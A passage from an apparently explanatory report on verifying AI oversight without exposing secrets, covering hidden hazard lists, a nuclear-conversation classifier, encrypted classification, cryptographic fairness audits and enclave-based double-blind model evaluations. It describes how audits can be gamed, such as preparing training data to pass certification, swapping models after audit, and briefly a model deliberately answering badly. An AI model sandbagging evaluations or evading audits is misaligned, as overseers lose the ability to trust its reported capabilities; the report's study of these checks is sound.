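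Two months later, 14 security researchers responded in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021). They accepted that Apple had used some of the best people in cryptography, but argued that it still hadn't produced a secure and trustworthy design. Their main objection was that the same system could search for anything. Neither the phone nor its owner can read the list, so a government could have images of a banned protest added without anyone noticing. Only a policy decision would prevent this. A software update could extend the search from photos to text, and the European Union was already discussing using this type of scanning against terrorism and organised crime.

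They also objected to searching people's own devices. The software would search every participating phone on behalf of someone else, without any suspicion of the owner, whereas antivirus software runs on a device to protect its owner. Criminals could learn to alter images to escape detection, while everyone else's phone would have one more component for attackers to exploit.

Ronald Rivest, one of the 14, also helped conceive SecureDNA. His two positions are compatible because someone ordering DNA is asking a company to make something potentially dangerous, while a photo library is private. Chatbot conversations fall between the two, since a company has to process them but many users treat them as private.

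Apple had already answered the central objection in August, when earlier critics raised it. It said it would refuse any government's demand to add other material, and promised technical limits. The list would contain only fingerprints that at least two child-safety organisations under different governments had each supplied. Apple would ship the same list to every iPhone and publish a hash of it, so users could check that their copy matched everyone else's.

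Apple paused the plan in September 2021, a month before *Bugs in our Pockets* appeared, and abandoned it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to a child-safety group, the company argued, much as its critics had, that scanning for one type of content could open the way to mass surveillance.

### Whether anyone can prove that a hidden list is honest

The changed-list objection applies to any secret list, including SecureDNA's. Hiding a list more thoroughly makes it harder for outsiders to check what is on it. SecureDNA's signed statements identify the version of the list, but a regulator can't tell from them whether that version is any good. Each proposed remedy addresses part of the problem.

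**Public commitments.** The list keeper publishes a commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes the list without revealing it. Apple's published hash was a simple form of this. If the keeper later adds an entry, the list no longer matches the value, so the keeper can't change the list unnoticed or use a different one for a particular person. But the keeper can still commit to a bad list, and every legitimate update needs a new commitment, which shows outsiders that the list changed but not why.

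The system uses only entries that two or more independent organisations submit separately. Suppose one organisation submits 10,000 entries and secretly includes 50 pictures of opposition leaders. If no other organisation submits those pictures, the system discards them. It also discards real abuse images that only one organisation has found. The method fails if the organisations face the same political pressure or copy from each other without checking.

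**Proofs that an item is absent.** In 2023 Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer designed a way for a list's keeper to prove that a particular lawful image is not on a committed list. A newspaper could ask for a proof about a photograph that embarrassed a minister. But nobody can ask about every lawful image, and a keeper that answered every request would tell criminals which of their images it had missed.

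If people review the matches, a reviewer who finds a protest leaflet will know that something is wrong with the list. This is a strong check if the reviewer is free to speak, but a government that can force entries onto the list may also be able to silence the reviewer.

Independent keepers combined with a public commitment would make a list of illegal photographs much harder to abuse, because organisations in many countries collect the same images. They would help less with a list about weapons, because few governments have detailed knowledge of nuclear weapons and those that do are unlikely to compare lists. An overseer would probably have to rely instead on inspectors with security clearance, backed by a law that defines what the list may contain.

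### Why conversations are harder to match

Private matching works best when the hazard has a fixed form. SecureDNA handles some variation by predicting altered versions of a hazard and adding them to its list. But Baum and colleagues expect AI protein design tools to gradually make this less effective, because these tools can produce sequences that look different but have the same function.

In ordinary language, people can ask for the same thing in countless ways, and the same words can have different meanings. "How do I get into the house without anyone noticing?" could come from a burglar or from someone planning a surprise party, and only the rest of the conversation shows which. A list of forbidden phrases would miss a burglar who chose his words carefully and flag the person planning the party.

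Matching could still catch exact copies in conversations, such as a known piece of malware or a passage from a leaked document, but an overseer needs a classifier to recognise a dangerous request phrased in new words. Matching would also carry a risk, because if a government's list contained classified facts, a match would confirm to the company, and perhaps to the user, that a guess was correct.

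### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, built such a classifier together. The NNSA couldn't share its classified knowledge of weapons, and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations.

The NNSA began by testing Anthropic's models itself. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA experts had been trying since April 2024 to draw dangerous information out of Claude in a top secret environment. They used what they learned to write a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it.

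Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it without real chats, the company generated more than 300 artificial prompts based on examples from the NNSA, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic improved the classifier, and they repeated the process. Neither side had to hand over its secrets, but this depended on careful drafting and invented examples rather than private matching.

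Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so that 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful:

share harmful = (1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Having no false alarms on 80 prompts is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of almost 4%. That would be far too high for real traffic, where nearly everyone who mentions nuclear weapons is harmless.

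When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it was already running experimentally on some of Claude's traffic. It flagged dangerous prompts from some of the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running. It also wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second system that summarises several flagged conversations together, which showed that the users were discussing current events. The announcement gives no error rates for real conversations.

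Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. In a later announcement about working with the Department of Energy, Anthropic lists the classifier among past projects. Neither announcement shows how many real attempts to get weapons information the classifier has caught.

The arrangement keeps users' conversations from the government, but not from Anthropic, whose software still reads the text. The classifier may also miss a conversation that is dangerous only because of a classified fact, since the NNSA can't put that fact on the list. The public can't see the list the NNSA did share, so users have to trust that it covers only nuclear weapons.

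### What it costs to run a classifier on encrypted text

Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it, could in principle protect both the conversation and the classifier. One party encrypts some text and sends it to a second party, which runs a model on it and returns an encrypted result that only the first party has the key to read.

This is slow because the encryption scheme can directly add and multiply encrypted numbers but not much else. A language model also uses division, exponentials and square roots, which programmers have to replace with long chains of additions and multiplications. Each multiplication uses up some of the encrypted data's capacity for further calculation, so the computer has to refresh the data regularly, which takes more time.

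The most recent figures come from Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*. Running Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards, on an encrypted input of 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) took 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre chip. An earlier method took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware, so the technique is improving quickly. Without encryption, the same calculation needs about 2 trillion operations, which an H100 can do in around a hundredth of a second, so encryption makes it tens of thousands of times slower.

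If renting the chip costs $3 an hour, each check costs about 31 cents. A service with a billion messages a day would need more than 4 million of these chips running constantly. A specialised classifier could be much smaller than Llama-3-8B, but if it were a hundredth of the size and took a hundredth of the time, the service would still need about 42,000 chips. Most conversations are also longer than 100 words, which would raise that number. Writing replies under encryption is harder still, because the model has to run again for each new token. *Cachemir* (2026) describes a system designed for this.

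Who holds the decryption key matters as much as the amount of computation required. Fan and colleagues designed their system for users who want to hide their prompts from the company running the model. The user gets the result, which doesn't help with oversight because someone planning an attack won't report their own score. A chatbot company could take the user's place, since it already has the conversation. It could encrypt a copy and send it to a government agency, which would run a secret classifier and return an encrypted score. The agency would learn nothing about the conversation, and the company would learn only the score.

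This would be affordable as a second check on conversations that an ordinary filter has already flagged. At 31 cents each, checking the 100,000 flagged conversations in the earlier example would cost about $31,000 if they were all short, and it might spare many harmless people from having a reviewer read their chats. But the agency might run a different classifier from the one it promised. Fan and colleagues assume that whoever runs the model follows the rules, so the company would also need proof of which model produced each score.

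## Auditing a hidden model with cryptographic proofs and secure computation

A company or agency that promises to run one model can secretly run another. An auditor could inspect the model to prevent this, but its owner usually treats it as a trade secret, and every extra copy of a frontier model increases the risk of theft. Commitments, secure multiparty computation and zero-knowledge proofs let an auditor check some facts about a model without seeing it. Researchers have built all three into fairness audits, mostly with models far smaller than those behind chatbots.

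### Commitments

A commitment can fix a hidden model or dataset in advance, just as it can fix a secret list. Suppose a bank approves anyone with a credit score of at least 640 and wants to show later that it never moved the cut-off. It adds a long random number to the end of "640", hashes the result and publishes the hash. When the bank reveals the cut-off and the random number, anyone can hash them and compare the result with the published hash.

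A commitment has to be binding, meaning the bank can't find a different cut-off that produces the same hash. It also has to be hiding, meaning nobody can work out the cut-off from the hash. Without the random number, an outsider could hash every possible credit score and see which one matched, as an attacker could with Bricman's hashed test answers.

A model's weights are also a list of numbers, so a developer can commit to billions of them with one short string. The string stops the developer from changing the model unnoticed, but an auditor can't use it to learn how the model behaves.

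### Secure multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. The computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced the problem in 1982 with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth.

Many systems use secret sharing, which splits each number into random-looking pieces. Suppose a bank and a regulator want to count the women among three loan applicants, but neither may learn any applicant's sex. Each applicant's answer is 1 for a woman or 0 for a man. The applicant sends the regulator a random digit, and sends the bank whichever digit makes the two add up to the answer when everyone ignores the tens:

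| | True answer | Bank's share | Regulator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Applicant 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Applicant 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Total, last digit only | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The bank adds up its column, gets 12, and keeps only the last digit, 2. The regulator gets 20 and keeps the 0. These add up to 2, the correct number of women, although each party saw only random digits. Real systems use much larger numbers so that the total isn't cut off.

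Each party can add shares on its own, but the parties normally have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers, and a neural network does an enormous number of multiplications.

### Fairness audits on divided data

In *Blind Justice*, Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) used secret sharing to certify that a model treats groups similarly while the company keeps the model secret. Each user sends ordinary details, such as income, to a regulator, and splits the sensitive detail, such as race, between the regulator and the company. The regulator and the company then learn whether the model passes, but nothing else about each other's data. Users can also hide their ordinary details, which roughly doubles the computation required.

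The researchers tried this on five public datasets, including German loan applications and police stops, each covering 512 to 65,536 people. Certifying a model took 0.25 to 0.83 seconds on a laptop. Training a fair model on the divided data took 1 to 111 minutes. These times exclude some preparation that the parties can do in advance, and the models were logistic regressions, which are little more than weighted sums.

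After certification, the regulator keeps a hash of the approved model. A user who loses a mortgage application can ask the regulator to check that the approved model would have made the same decision. This check catches a company that switches models only if someone challenges a decision that the switch changed. The scheme also requires the company and the regulator to follow the procedure and not pool their shares, since together they could read everyone's race.

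*PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) describes a fairness audit that hides the test data as well as the model. The company splits its model into secret shares held by two or three servers, and an outside investigator does the same with the test data. The servers compute the fairness statistics on these shares and send their shares of the result to the investigator, who combines them. No single server learns the model, the data or even the number of people in each group.

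The time this takes depends heavily on how much the two sides trust the servers:

| Model and test data | Servers | Time if servers follow the rules | Time if a server may cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 parameters, 200 loan applicants | Two | 3.3 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 47 parameters, 200 loan applicants | Three | 1.4 seconds | 6.4 seconds |
| 1.48 million parameters, 56 images of faces | Two | 98 minutes | 11.9 hours |
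| 1.48 million parameters, 56 images of faces | Three | 30 seconds | 3.3 minutes |

With two servers, each side can run its own and doesn't have to trust the other. With three, the method is secure only if at most one server is corrupt. Accepting that assumption cut the slowest audit from half a day to a few minutes. Running the model took almost all the time. In the 11.9-hour audit, classifying each image took nearly 13 minutes, while comparing the groups took less than four minutes. Fifty-six images are also far too few for a serious fairness audit of a model that sorts faces into seven emotions.

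Secure computation hides the inputs, but the result can still reveal information about them, so an auditor may need to add noise before publishing statistics about small groups.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. Ben holds them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would be right only half the time, so the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

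To prove something about a model, software rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications. The developer then proves that it knows secret weights w for which

C(x, w) = y

where C is the whole calculation, x is the public input and y is the public result. It also proves that w matches an earlier commitment, which ties the proof to one particular model. Most recent systems replace Ben's random choices with the output of a hash function, so the developer can produce a single file that anyone can check later.

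Producing a proof often takes thousands of times as much work as the calculation it verifies, but checking the proof can be very quick. The published systems therefore limit what they try to prove, and they differ mainly in how much they limit it.

### What companies have proved about fairness

Confidential-PROFITT works on decision trees, which classify people through a series of simple questions. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a company uses it to prove that it trained a tree under fairness constraints, while keeping the tree and the training data secret. In *OATH*, Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) put the time needed at about 0.0005 seconds per customer query. Although Shamsabadi helped create Confidential-PROFITT, the three object that a company could choose unusually easy training data, or train a fair tree and then use a different one.

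Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, gave each customer a personal certificate instead. It contains a distance ε, and the company proves that

if the distance between x and x* is at most ε, then f(x) = f(x*)

Here f is the model, x* is the customer, x is any other possible customer, and the distance ignores sensitive details such as sex. A larger ε means the model would give the same decision to a wider range of similar people, whatever their sex or race. To reduce the computation the proof requires, the company proves a lower limit on ε rather than its exact value.

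On German credit data, producing a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average on one processor, and the file was only 43.5 kilobytes. But the networks were tiny. For a network with 130 parameters on a larger dataset, Franzese and colleagues put the time at almost four minutes per customer, plus 80 seconds beforehand. A certificate also covers only one customer and their near neighbours, so a company could issue many good certificates and still approve far fewer women than men.

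ZKAudit, which Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues describe in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), is the most flexible of these systems. A developer first commits to its training data and finished model, and proves that training on the data produced the model. An auditor can then propose any calculation on the data and model, such as a search for copyrighted images, and the developer returns the answer with a proof.

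They tested it on image classifiers and a small film recommender. The cheapest audits cost $10 for the recommender and $108 for an image classifier, and checking each proof took about 10 milliseconds. Proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Secure multiparty computation would have been far more expensive. They roughly estimated that training a simple eight-layer network that way could require 5 petabytes of messages and cost $450,000 in network fees.

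ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture but not its weights. A developer also has to be able to refuse a calculation, because one such as "return the first training record" would expose training data.

### How OATH audits a service in use

Franzese and colleagues designed OATH to cover the decisions that customers actually receive. Applied to a bank, it works in three phases:

1. **Certification.** The bank trains its model privately, then sets a separate cut-off score for each group so that their approval rates come out close. It commits to the model and to a set of example applicants, and proves that the demographic parity gap among those applicants is below a public limit.
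2. **Answering customers.** A customer sends the bank a signed application and receives a signed decision. The customer then sends the auditor a hash of the application, the decision and some random numbers. If the records later disagree, the signatures show who changed them.
3. **Audit.** The bank commits to its records of all applications and decisions. It proves that the gap across all of them is below the limit. The auditor then picks random records from each group, and the bank proves that the certified model made those decisions and that the records match the customers' hashes.

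The auditor learns the size of each group but sees no application and none of the model's weights.

Checking answers at random avoids most of the work of checking them all. Suppose a provider cheats on 1% of its answers and the auditor checks 300 at random. The probability that the auditor catches the cheating is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, whether the provider has given ten thousand answers or ten billion. The provider must commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check.

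Rare cheating is much harder to catch. If the provider cheats on 0.1% of answers, 300 checks catch it only 26% of the time, and the auditor needs about 3,000 checks to catch it 95% of the time. A provider that gives a different model to one customer in a million would almost certainly escape detection with either number of checks.

OATH needs checks from each group because a bank could hide discrimination against a small group by falsifying very few records. To shift the measured gap by ε, the bank has to falsify at least ε/2 of the records in one of the two groups. If the auditor checks ν records from each, then

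chance of catching the bank ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

An audit with 182 checks per group has at least a 99% chance of catching a bank that understates its gap by 5 percentage points. Franzese and colleagues used 3,800 checks per group. With that many, a bank that shifted the gap by one point would have about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection, and a bank that shifted it by a quarter of a point would have a chance of just under 1%.

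### What OATH costs and assumes

Franzese and colleagues ran OATH with logistic regression on five datasets, covering recidivism, crime rates, credit card payments, income and German loans. Certification took from 10 seconds for 1,993 records to 157 seconds for 45,222. Each customer waited about a quarter of a second, and an audit with 7,600 checks took about 83 minutes. All the parties ran on one laptop, so the times don't include the delays of a real network.

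They also measured a neural network with 130 parameters. For larger image classifiers they estimated the times, using an existing system called Mystique to prove each run of the model. They spread the cost over a million customer queries:

| Model | Parameters | Proving every answer | OATH's average per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 62,000 | 5.9 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 333 seconds | 6.1 seconds |
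| ResNet-101 | 42.5 million | 535 seconds | 9.7 seconds |

At an average of 9.7 seconds per answer, a million answers would take about 112 days of computing. Proving every answer would take about 17 years.

OATH protects customers' data from the auditor but not from the bank, which sees each customer's sex or race and uses it to choose a cut-off. Kilbertus and colleagues tried to avoid this because treating people differently based on a sensitive detail is itself a form of discrimination. OATH also relies on customers to tell the truth about themselves, and on the bank and auditor not to collude or invent customers.

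### The systems that followed

Later research has focused on making such proofs usable in ordinary companies. *ZK-SR117* (2026) reports a test on real US mortgage applications from 2022. The system split 32,768 records among 32 proofs, each of which took less than four seconds to produce. The proved demographic parity gap was within 0.0029, or about 0.3 percentage points, of the true gap. Two other parts of the design are still proposals: a sampling procedure meant to stop a bank from choosing flattering records, and an extension to other banking rules, such as those on whether a model stays accurate as conditions change.

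In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) built a framework that lets a company use different proof systems without redesigning its software for each one. They recommend complete proofs for occasional audits that a regulator requests, where a long wait is acceptable. For a constant stream of answers, they think checking a sample or using protected hardware may be enough. They also advise companies to prefer proof systems that quantum computers couldn't break, when these are available.

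### How a company can pass an honest audit

A valid proof can still mislead, because it covers only the data in the audit. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed how much a model's behavior on the audit data can differ from its behavior elsewhere. A company that sees the audit data in advance can prepare its training data so that the model behaves well on those cases and badly on others. The company then trains the model honestly on the prepared data, so even a proof of correct training does not reveal the manipulation.

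In one experiment, a model was more than 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on new cases from the same population. In other experiments, the demographic parity gap was close to zero in the audit and close to its maximum in use. The method worked even when the company knew only a small part of the audit data. Standard statistical tests for suspicious training data regularly missed it.

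Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification systems and found six at least partly vulnerable, including Confidential-PROFITT. Several were vulnerable because their published descriptions suggested using public test data. The researchers rated FairProof and OATH as resistant because both keep checking real customers' queries once the model is in use. One of the researchers also worked on OATH, but the reasoning is easy to follow without relying on that researcher's judgement. The main experiments used decision trees, with only preliminary tests on neural networks, so they don't show how easily someone could carry out such an attack with a large language model.

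The remedy is to change the order of events. The company commits to its model first, the auditor then draws fresh test data, and only after that does the company produce its proof. It can no longer prepare for the test. If the auditor uses n random cases, the chance of a seriously wrong verdict is at most

2 × e^(−2nδ²)

where δ is a margin of error. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5% and chooses δ = 2%. Any model with a measured error rate up to 7% passes, and the auditor can be confident that a passing model's true rate is no more than 9%. With 10,000 cases, the chance of being wrong is less than one in a thousand. Halving the margin takes 40,000 cases.

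The auditor also can't reuse the data, because the company has now seen it. Luck and colleagues consider a secure audit unlikely if it relies on a public test or keeps using the same private one.

This remedy doesn't work for every kind of proof. A company can prove that it trained a model using a method that protects people's privacy, but it still chooses the training data, and a bad choice can undermine the protection. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person in the dataset could sign their own record to prevent the company from adding copies, but nobody has yet built an efficient version.

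Fresh data also doesn't help if the auditor measures the wrong thing. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 50 in each group would repay. A bank approves exactly the 50 men who would repay, but picks 50 women at random. The approval rates are equal, so the demographic parity gap is zero, yet every creditworthy man gets a loan and only about half the creditworthy women do. Comparing approval rates among people who would repay would expose this. But some definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible, so someone has to decide which ones matter before the cryptographic audit begins.

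### Whether people would share their data

Many fairness audits depend on people volunteering sensitive details. The EU's AI Act allows companies to process such data to look for bias in high-risk systems if they use strong privacy protection. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe on whether they would share their sensitive data for an audit that used secure multiparty computation to examine hiring software.

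Participants first ranked seven features of an audit by importance, including its fairness goal, the payment, the type of data, how the audit would protect the data and who would run it. They then chose between hypothetical audits that combined these features in different ways, which let the researchers work out what actually influenced their decisions.

The two methods produced different results. When ranking features, people put privacy first, especially the type of data and how well the audit protected it. When choosing between audits, they gave more weight to the fairness goal and the payment. They preferred splitting data between organisations to only anonymising it, and trusted research centres more than companies. Surprisingly, people were more willing to take part when an audit involved more data or wider use of it. He and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought their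 data would then do more good. People who already took steps to protect their privacy cared less about the fairness goal and payment, and more about the risks.

These choices were about imaginary audits, and people may behave differently when a real employer is involved. But the Boston Women's Workforce Council does use secure computation in practice, to measure pay gaps between groups without anyone having to reveal private pay data.

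The audit's accuracy depends on who volunteers as much as on how many do. In the earlier loan example, the bank approved 60% of group A and 45% of group B (180 of 400 people). Suppose volunteers from group A are representative, but in group B 75% of approved applicants share their data and only 40% of refused applicants do. The audit then includes 135 approvals and 88 refusals from group B, an approval rate of 61%. It therefore misses the 15-point gap between the groups, even though the cryptography worked perfectly.

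### What a developer could prove about a frontier model

The same tools could produce a useful statement about dangerous knowledge, such as "this model answered no more than 90 of these 300 questions correctly". An audit could go like this:

1. The evaluator commits to the questions and the answer key, so that nobody can change the test to get a particular result.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
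3. The evaluator sends the questions, along with the prompts and settings to use.
4. The developer runs the model and proves that the score is below the limit.

The evaluator should choose the prompts, because the developer wants a low score and could get one by prompting the model badly. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to handle because marking them only requires comparing letters. If a second model marks written answers, the proof has to cover that model's calculations too.

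A cryptographic proof can't establish that a model is safe, because nobody can write safety as a calculation on a fixed set of inputs. A developer can prove that a model scored 25%, but not that better prompts, extra tools or further training wouldn't have raised the score to 80%. The proof also can't show whether the model was deliberately answering badly. If the developer later updates the model, the commitment to the old weights won't match the new ones.

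Test questions are a more immediate problem, because the developer has to read them in the procedure above. Every audit therefore reveals hazardous questions to another organisation, and those questions can't be reused. Luck and colleagues' 10,000 fresh cases would be nearly three times as many as WMDP contains, and would cost roughly half a million dollars at WMDP's price per question. With only 322 questions, the number in the original Virology Capabilities Test, the same formula gives a margin of about 11 points at the same level of confidence. A model could then pass with a true score 22 points above the limit. The evaluator can still prove an exact score on those 322 questions, but can infer much less about the model's ability in the wider subject.

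Splitting both the model and the questions between servers, as PrivFair does, would protect each side's secrets and let the evaluator reuse the questions. This comes close to the ideal Song and colleagues described. Publishing the result for each question would still reveal some information, so the evaluator should release only the total.

ZKAudit might also let a developer prove that its committed training data contained nothing from a list of restricted virus data, without showing anyone the rest of the dataset. That would help enforce the Biosecurity Data Levels only if the developer could also prove that it trained the model on that dataset and no other, which is the part that takes the most computation.

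Proofs also depend on someone being able to require them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but Ansari rated none adequate against a technically advanced state that runs the model itself.

### What proofs cost for large language models

Complete proofs currently require too much computation for most frontier evaluations. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes them as "computationally prohibitive" for language models with tens of billions of parameters, and the largest models are bigger than that. Longer answers require even more computation, and an agent in a cyber test may generate text for hours.

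Systems with weaker guarantees run much faster. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite one called Priveri, which took 22.1 seconds to run Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Several parties run the model together on data divided among them, and use hidden test inputs to check whether anyone has substituted a different model. This is very likely to catch cheating but offers no proof, and it fails if the parties collude. At 22.1 seconds per question, a 300-question test would take less than two hours, though longer answers would take more time.

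Complete proofs are already more practical for the smaller models that surround a chatbot, such as the filters that flag dangerous conversations. Suppose a company commits to a filter that takes as long to prove as ResNet-101, at 535 seconds per run. Proving all 100,000 flags in the earlier monitoring example would take one machine about 20 months. Proving a random sample of 300 would take 45 hours, and would give an auditor a 95% chance of noticing if the company had used a different filter for even 1% of all the flags.

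## Testing a model inside protected hardware

Even with a cryptographic proof, the developer has to read the evaluator's hazardous questions. The developer is unlikely to give the evaluator its model instead. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model in order to keep its questions private. Testing through the developer's online service also exposes the questions, because they reach the developer's computers in readable form. The developer can promise to delete them, but the evaluator can't check that it has.

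A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is protected hardware that runs a program while hiding its data from the machine's owner. Each side can send its secrets to the enclave instead of to the other side. The model runs much as it normally would, so this takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but both sides have to trust the company that made the chip.

### How the hardware shows what it ran

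The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private key for signing. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Remote attestation is a signed statement from the chip of exactly which program it ran. A test could go like this:

1. **Agree on a program.** Both sides inspect the source code of a program that loads a model and some questions, marks the answers, releases a score and erases everything else. Each side works out the program's hash.
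2. **Start the enclave.** The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the operating system up to the test program.
3. **Check the report.** Each side sends a new random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number, the hashes and a fresh public key. The random number shows that nobody has substituted an old report.
4. **Send the secrets.** If the hashes match, the developer encrypts the model and the evaluator encrypts the questions, in a way that only this enclave can reverse.
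5. **Run the test.** The hardware signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model and the questions. The score leaves the enclave, which then shuts down.

While the program runs, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so the machine's owner would find only scrambled data there.

The signed report would still be valid if the agreed program contained a line that copied the questions to the developer. Both sides therefore need a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file with the same hash. Otherwise they know that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does.

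Inspection is harder when the code is a trade secret, as the software that runs a frontier model often is. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side hide parts of its code, provided those parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list would contain open-source mathematical operations that can't send data anywhere. The evaluator could then be fairly confident that the hidden code doesn't leak the questions.

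### From a fairness audit to Attestable Audits

Fairness auditors used this design before safety evaluators did. In 2022 Saerom Park, Seongmin Kim and Yeon-sup Lim published an audit that ran inside Intel's SGX enclaves. It checked a model for discrimination while hiding both the model and the personal data, and customers could then verify that they were dealing with the certified model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) lists this audit, alongside later safety audits, as an alternative to zero-knowledge proofs that needs less computation. Early enclaves such as SGX had too little memory for large models, but newer ones can protect a whole virtual machine.

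*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to safety tests of language models. An enclave runs the test and publishes the signed result in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks that the model's hash matches the audited one and signs each reply. A company therefore can't pass the test with one model and serve another to customers who check the signatures.

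Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which couldn't use a graphics chip (GPU), so a compressed version of the model ran on ordinary processors. The researchers used 500 prompts from each of three public tests: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects; XSum, which asks for summaries of news articles; and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke offensive replies.

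| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Going by the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The extra cost they report, 21.7 times, is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Even so, writing 500 answers of 100 tokens each would cost only $2.90 in the enclave, though it would take about seven and a half hours, compared with 6 cents and four minutes on the GPU. That would be tolerable for a short written test, but not for a test of an agent that works for a day.

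The lower MMLU score matters more in a test of dangerous knowledge, because a compressed model may look safer than the one the company sells. The enclave can certify that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two are equally capable. Newer enclaves that include a GPU avoid most of this problem when the full model fits inside them. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate that protection slows its H100 chip by less than 5%.

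### The PySyft pilots

OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops PySyft, free software that lets organisations submit code to each other, approve it and run it on data they don't share. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and Britain's AISI, which used an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for one of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions.

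A researcher first wrote the test using mock versions of the model and data, and both organisations then approved the code. The whole process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. The computers needed 71 seconds of that to move the files, run the test and return the result. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a test this way, but it involved no real secrets and left the model's architecture visible.

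OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports the first use with real secrets. Google DeepMind announced the evaluation in August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model that Google had already released. AVERI used prompts from the AILuminate safety test, none of which any model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

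Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or replies. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the replies themselves. Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure, not about Gemini's safety.

The protection also had three gaps. Google couldn't rewrite all its software using open-source functions in time, so some code ran without inspection. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the operating system's build exactly. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

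Enclaves normally protect users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model under test, so an evaluator who feared that Google might read the questions still had to trust it to some extent. A cloud owned by neither side, as in the 2024 trial, would be better. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to matter most for sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or those run by governments. The evaluators who run such tests are the least likely to accept gaps in protection like this one.

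### An AI auditor that answers yes or no

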